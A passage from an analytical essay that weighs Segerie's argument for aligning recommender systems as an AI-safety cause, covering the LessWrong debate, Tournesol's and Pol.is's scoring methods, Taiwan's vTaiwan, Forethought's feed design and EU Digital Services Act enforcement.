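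They also expected companies to align their recommenders eventually, once someone had shown that it was practical and profitable, so extra research would only make this happen sooner. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring it forward by three years. On this view, the benefit is three years of better feeds, so someone who counts the distant future would have to make r very small.

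Hoang made a bolder claim in 2020, with fewer calculations to support it. One reader voted his essay down because an author who calls something the greatest priority cause should at least compare it with other causes on scale, neglectedness and tractability. Another, Michael St. Jules, noted that poor countries already have well-understood health measures that don't depend on recommenders, and thought that targeted advertising would probably do more for animals than better recommendations would. Hoang replied that YouTube's reach made the scale at least as large as any other cause's, but admitted that tractability was harder to estimate. He also took Vendrov and Nixon's low confidence as a sign of how neglected the subject was. But people can be unsure of a problem's size because it is hard to measure, even if many of them study it.

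### Shah's objections

Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter on the field, questioned whether Vendrov and Nixon had a problem to solve. He went through the four links they gave as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and mental capacity, whose findings might equally be due to email. He was unsure whether recommenders did major harm.

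Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak, and a note to that effect was added to the essay in October 2021. His argument could withstand the concession because it rested on spillover. The same concession would weaken Segerie's argument far more, though he can draw on better evidence than Vendrov had in 2021, including the feed experiments published since.

Shah's next objection would apply even if there were better evidence of harm. He argued that without a specific problem to fix, reformers face "huge sign uncertainty", meaning that a reform could as easily do harm as good. Vendrov answered that some changes would help in most circumstances, whether or not recommenders were doing damage. He suggested training recommenders on what people say after reflection, letting users describe what they want in ordinary language, and opening the systems to researchers.

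Shah replied by describing how each could fail. A model trained on too few considered judgments might promote something terrible that its training data did not cover. People asked to reflect might disapprove of all their "unvirtuous" fun, get a duller feed and leave. Users who could ask for anything might ask for proof that their opponents are awful. If researchers found biases inside a system, bad publicity might force the company to drop it and leave users with nothing.

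Experiments on real feeds have since produced milder surprises of this kind. For example, Facebook's chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content. Such surprises are a reason to test a reform before campaigning for it, which is now possible. They are a weaker reason to leave recommenders alone, because companies already change them constantly with the same uncertainty about the effects on society.

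Shah's last argument was that a person whose main concern is AGI alignment should do whatever helps AGI alignment most, and he did not expect that to be recommender work. He thought personal talent would rarely change the answer, since recommender alignment needs skills that some kinds of AGI alignment research also need. He also thought the two problems differed in kind, because a dangerous AI would deliberately make plans in situations its designers had not foreseen, and recommenders do not. Vendrov countered that some recommenders, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for results), could carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah doubted this because he suspected that most such systems repeat what worked before.

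This doesn't undermine Segerie's political argument, since a recommender can mislead voters without planning anything. But it does weaken Hoang's hope that work on current algorithms would be good practice for aligning future ones.

Tractability also worried alenoach, who considered good recommenders more important for public knowledge than prediction markets, a favourite project on LessWrong. But alenoach did not know whether pressure on companies, regulation or research would achieve anything, and noted that Tournesol struggled to grow even though its software was fairly mature. Someone replied that people had once said the same about AGI safety, where governance work had turned out much more tractable than expected. The comparison is encouraging, but success in one area of policy is weak evidence about another. In 2026 Segerie also complained that governments and companies were not applying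 even the AI safety measures everyone already knew about.

### The ten-year condition and Segerie's own work

Segerie published the post in October 2024, so his ten-year condition refers to late 2034 or later. By early 2025, the median forecasts for AGI on Metaculus and Manifold were roughly 2030, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said it was about three years away. In 2026 Segerie wrote that a catastrophe was plausibly only a few years away. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt and others published that July, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. If these dates are right, there is little time for the chain in Segerie's footnote to happen.

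But superintelligence could arrive later than the median date. Suppose someone sees a one in four chance that it takes longer than ten years, and thinks that better feeds can lower the risk only in that case. They should use a quarter of the c they would otherwise use. So for most people who follow the forecasts, the ten-year condition reduces the value of recommender work without removing it.

Segerie put his own effort into other work. He initiated and co-led the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign for rules to prevent catastrophic risks from AI, and continued to run CeSIA. In his 2026 post, he argues that AI safety now needs advocacy more than research. He cites a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of CAIP, an AI policy group in Washington, that the field in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would like at least as many advocates as researchers.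 None of the projects he proposes in the post concerns recommender systems.

In 2024, Segerie called the ignorance of the public and policymakers about AI risk a huge bottleneck and hoped that better feeds would reduce it. In 2026 he still blames ignorance, but he wants advocates to talk directly to the hundred to a thousand most influential policymakers, as well as their advisers and leading journalists. This skips the two slowest steps in his earlier argument, reforming the feeds and educating the public. He reports that about 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. They are still only 7% of Congress, but awareness there grew without any reform of recommenders.

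Segerie's choice to work on something else is weak evidence against recommender work. He already led an AI policy organisation when he wrote the 2024 post, and in the later post he warns readers to discount what he says because he runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy. Given his shorter timelines, his own condition would have led him to other work anyway.

Part of his case for advocacy even supports giving priority to recommenders. He argues that one conversation rarely changes a mind, citing a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He says people come to treat an issue as a priority when they encounter it repeatedly, in several places and from several sources. For anyone who gets their news from a feed, a recommender strongly affects how often they encounter an issue. In one footnote he returns to his earlier complaint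 about mute news, saying it is revealing about "the information ecosystem" that reports of AI breaking into government systems are not the top story in the world.

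## The proposed remedies and how they have fared

Segerie's remedies share the aim of serving people's volition, or considered choice, which he says can differ from their preferences. In a footnote, he argues that a better recommender could do this, in reply to an imagined libertarian who objects that what matters is whatever people choose to watch. If people still want fast food after thinking about it, Segerie accepts their choice.

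KGI makes a similar comparison in a passage of *Better Feeds* that Katarzyna Szymielewicz quotes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*. In it, a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills the bowl, although the guest had hoped to eat healthier food. Like the host, a recommender that learns only from clicks gives people more of what they have consumed, even if they would rather have something else.

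Segerie's concession about fast food separates the aim of serving users' volition from his political argument. Someone might decide, after careful thought, that they want comedy in the evening and no news at all. A feed that served their volition perfectly would then leave them as ignorant of AI risk as before. To conclude that such feeds would make the public better informed, Segerie also has to assume that most people, on reflection, want to hear about important subjects.

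A platform can't observe what people would want on reflection, so somebody has to ask. Tournesol asks volunteers what everyone should see.

### How Tournesol scores videos

Volunteers on Tournesol pick two YouTube videos and move a slider from −10 to 10 to show which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. They can also compare the videos on criteria such as "reliable and not misleading" and "important and actionable", according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) explains the method the site has used since September 2023 to turn these comparisons into scores. This method replaced an algorithm that calculated each volunteer's scores and the overall scores together, described in the project's founding paper, *Tournesol* (2021).

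The software first decides how far to trust each account. It gives an account full trust, a score of 1, if its email address comes from an organisation where outsiders can't easily create addresses, such as the World Health Organization. Other people need someone to vouch for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person passes on about 0.13 of trust. If the same user vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, those accounts receive less than 0.8 in total. Even if the fake accounts then vouch for one another, one fully trusted user's vouches can never add more than 4 to the total trust on the site.

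Accounts with no trust still get a small vote, because Tournesol's users wanted newcomers to count. For each video, the software caps the total extra voting power it gives such accounts at 2 votes plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated the video. If 30 fully trusted people have rated it, the cap is 5 votes, which a thousand fake accounts would have to share. Judgments that a user keeps private count half as much as public ones.

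Next, the software estimates a score for every video each volunteer has compared, using a relative of the methods that rank chess players from their games. Volunteers use the scale differently, so it adjusts their scores to match those of up to 100 trusted and very active users. It then combines the adjusted scores. In simplified form, leaving out the allowance for uncertain scores, a video's overall score is the number m that minimises

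m² / (2L) + Σ (voting right × cost of disagreement)

The sum runs over everyone who rated the video, and L is 0.1. If m is above a volunteer's own score, the cost is the gap between them. If m is below it, the cost is a quarter of the gap. (The paper prints these two weights the other way round, which would have the opposite effect to the one it describes.)

Each volunteer therefore pulls the result towards their own score with a force no greater than their voting right, which is at most 1, however extreme the score. The first term pulls the result back towards zero with a force that grows by 10 for every point m moves away. So one volunteer can shift the result by at most a tenth of a point in this step, or about ten points on the scale from −100 to 100 that the site displays.

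The unequal penalties favour videos that few people object to. Suppose 100 fully trusted volunteers all give one video 0.5, while half of them give another video 2 and the other half give it −1. Both videos average 0.5, but the formula gives the first 0.5 and the second −1, which the site would display as about 45 and −71.

Fake accounts have the most power over videos that few trusted people have rated. If only two have, the cap is 2.2, so the fakes can outvote them, though they can't move the displayed score by more than about 22 points. Many videos may be in this position. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons, some by the same person.

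In tests on simulated users, Hoang and colleagues found that loosening the limit on each user's influence made the scores more accurate when most users were honest, but easier to manipulate when they were not. The simulations tested whether the scores reflect volunteers' judgments, not whether people who watch the recommended videos end up better informed. The method also does not measure volition in Segerie's sense, because volunteers judge what others should see. Hoang and colleagues list learning people's volitions among the improvements still to be made.

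In the comments on Segerie's post, alenoach thought Tournesol's software was fairly mature, but another reader thought Tournesol wasn't really mature, especially for content that isn't in French. Both can be right, because the code can work well while there are still too few ratings of English content to be useful.

Tournesol's reach is still tiny. It cannot change YouTube's ranking, so its browser extension adds recommendations to the YouTube homepage of anyone who installs it. Its page in Mozilla's add-on store lists 1,707 users for the Firefox version, and ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* lists 38 reviews for the Chrome version. YouTube has more than 400 million monthly users in the EU alone. People who install such an extension probably already want more serious videos, but to address the problem Segerie describes, Tournesol would need to reach people who don't.

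### Forethought's aligned recommender

In *Design Sketches* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, proposes a feed that people would enjoy in the moment and still be glad to have seen weeks later. The software would gather items from several platforms and ask users a few days after they saw something whether it had been worthwhile. It would also conduct occasional longer interviews, and use all these answers to interpret the much more plentiful data on what people click. Users could make requests in ordinary language, such as for something light but not mindless.

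Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible and that data and money are the harder problems. People may not know what they want from a feed, or may misjudge afterwards what was useful. A good system also needs many considered judgments from users, who may not bother to give them until it works well. An add-on that filters existing platforms would cut their advertising revenue, so they might block it, while a new platform would have to start without any users. Forethought hopes that people who are unhappy with their social media use would pay for something better, and that large platforms would respond once they began losing users.

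The technical idea is older than today's language models. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, the software developer Dave Griffith responded to the sketch by saying he had built such a recommender about twelve years earlier.

Like Segerie, Forethought connects better feeds with the risk from AI, but more directly. It argues that people who are better informed and clearer about their own values will make fewer obvious mistakes, including in decisions about AI. This would apply to a minister or a laboratory's chief executive who used the tool, even if public opinion did not change. Forethought admits, though, that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world.

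Segerie's name does not appear in the sketch's main text or acknowledgements. The acknowledgements do name well-known figures in effective altruism and AI safety, including the philosopher Will MacAskill and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. So people in Segerie's own community were giving the subject some thought by early 2026. Forethought's overview of the wider programme, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), lists aligned recommenders as one of 19 technologies, alongside tools for forecasting, negotiation and checking sources. Forethought called the sketch a rough research note and invited others to build the system.

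### Pol.is and Taiwan's democracy

Segerie's most ambitious example is Taiwan. In 2014, students in the Sunflower Movement occupied the island's parliament for more than three weeks to protest against a trade agreement with China. Afterwards, volunteer programmers and officials set up vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online with a program called Pol.is.

In a Pol.is discussion, participants vote on short statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the participants into a few groups.

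It then looks for statements that every group accepts. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), and it multiplies the results. Suppose 98 people in a large group and 18 in a small one vote on two statements:

| | Agree, large group | Agree, small group | Agree overall | Pol.is score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 97 of 98 | 1 of 18 | 84% | 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
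| Statement B | 69 of 98 | 13 of 18 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but Pol.is ranks B far higher because both groups accept it. Tournesol's formula is meant to do something similar, though it doesn't first divide people into groups.

The best-known discussion, in 2015, was about Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company turned out to agree on requirements such as insurance and professional licences for drivers, and the government used these points in new rules the following year. Uber nevertheless suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later using licensed rental cars.

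By 2018, vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues, and its organisers said about 80% of them had led to some government action. Most concerned the digital economy, such as online alcohol sales. The government had no duty to follow the results, and it used the process less after 2018. vTaiwan's record is respectable for a consultation tool, but 26 issues are a small part of a country's lawmaking.

Segerie goes much further, writing that Taiwan was the only country to improve drastically as a democracy over the past decade and calling this arguably strong evidence that digital democracy is "both tractable and extremely effective". The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index gives him some support. Taiwan's score rose from 7.65 out of 10 in 2014 to 8.99 in 2021, which moved it from a "flawed" to a "full" democracy. But the timing fits his explanation poorly. The score was still only 7.73 in 2019,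 after vTaiwan's busiest years, and nearly all of the rise came in 2020, when Taiwan had a high-turnout presidential election and a successful early response to Covid-19.

Other measures of democracy contradict the claim that only Taiwan improved. V-Dem, whose reports Segerie cites for the worldwide decline in democracy, already rated Taiwan highly in 2014 and has changed its score little since. V-Dem recorded a much larger improvement in The Gambia, whose longtime dictator lost an election in 2016.

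If digital tools strengthened Taiwan's democracy, they did so without reforming the feeds that Segerie worries about. The example supports building separate places for public deliberation and, if anything, suggests that a democracy can do well without better feeds.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU has tried to change the feeds themselves. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which Segerie lists among the foundations for better recommenders, applies in stages according to a platform's size. Several duties cover all but the smallest platforms:

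- Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what they recommend, and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily.
- Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, advised platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on their behaviour.

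Steve Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The Commission enforces these rules itself. Under Article 34, the companies must assess the risks their services pose to, among other things, elections, public debate and mental health. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing their recommenders. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user.

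Article 38 has changed little so far. Szymielewicz, of the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, writes that the alternative feeds are mostly chronological or based on popularity, and that no large platform makes them the default. Few users choose them, and many of those who do soon switch back. These users have only rejected a poor substitute, but platforms can then claim that people prefer feeds ranked for engagement.

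She sees more promise in Article 25. She argues that it may count as manipulation when a platform systematically exploits impulsive behaviour and gives people no useful way to express considered preferences. That reading would put something close to Segerie's idea of volition into EU law. So far the Commission has used the article in a simpler case, against X's blue tick. Anyone could buy the tick, although it appeared to show that X had verified the account.

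The Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA by early December 2026. The main steps on the European Commission's enforcement list that concern fines or recommenders since December 2025 are:

| Date | Company | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | Blue tick, advertising records, researchers' access to data |
| 26 January 2026 | X | Investigation | Recommender systems and the Grok chatbot |
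| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Addictive design |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | Fine of €200 million | Illegal products |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings | Addictive design |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Fine of €550 million | Prohibited, unsafe and counterfeit products |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

None of the fines punished a social media company for how it ranks posts. Temu and AliExpress are online shops. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives the grounds for X's fine, and The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* gives the grounds for AliExpress's fine, the largest. The Commission's latest step, on 3 December 2026, was a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements.

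The preliminary findings come closer to Segerie's concern. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the features at issue in Meta's case include endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. In the November announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objected that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the subject is sadness or body image. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated viewing as "positive signs of interest". This is another example of the potato chip problem. TikTok disputes the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

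These cases mostly concern mental health and children. The harm that matters most to Segerie's argument is damage to politics. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok over this kind of harm in December 2024, after a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election following a huge campaign on the app. Two years later, it has published no preliminary findings. YouTube, the platform at the centre of both Hoang's and Segerie's arguments, has more EU users than any other service on the list, but the Commission has sent it only requests for information. The Commission asked about YouTube's recommender in one of these, sent in October 2024, the month of Segerie's post.

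The pace of enforcement matters because Segerie's case depends on there being enough time. The Commission opened its first TikTok case in February 2024 and took almost three years to reach a preliminary finding on rabbit holes. TikTok can still reply, and it can challenge an adverse decision in court. The law could make an important difference within Segerie's ten years but is unlikely to within three.

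### Suggestions from the comments

Because the Commission's enforcement team was short of staff, a commenter on LessWrong suggested building tools to detect breaches of the DSA automatically, if the Commission would accept them. Szymielewicz's account suggests that such help would still be useful. In their first risk reports, the companies reused much old material and wrote little about how design choices create risk, while independent audits and researchers' access to platform data were only beginning. People who already test AI systems could bring relevant skills to this work.

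Another reader wanted recommenders that users could edit and carry between platforms. Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed for others to use, comes closest, but the reader found that most of its feeds were simple keyword searches. Panoptykon had sought something similar in 2021, when it campaigned for the DSA to force the largest platforms to admit other organisations' recommenders, but lawmakers left this out. User control would also let people choose a more hostile feed, as Shah had warned.

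Two more suggestions were labels. One reader wanted warnings about addictive algorithms, like those on cigarettes, and Minnesota, California and New York have since passed laws requiring mental health warnings on social media. Such a warning might reduce the time people spend on a feed without improving what it shows them. Another reader proposed a Nutri-Score for recommenders, after the label that grades food from A to E in France and several other countries. A grade could put pressure on companies without banning anything, but someone would first have to decide what a good feed is and get the data to measure it, which is harder than measuring the sugar in food.

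Readers also called for research into which cognitive biases recommenders exploit and which groups, such as children, are most susceptible. One commenter replied that this would be very good and that they might hold a hackathon or "ideathon" on it in January 2025. Nobody in the thread later reported that the event had taken place.
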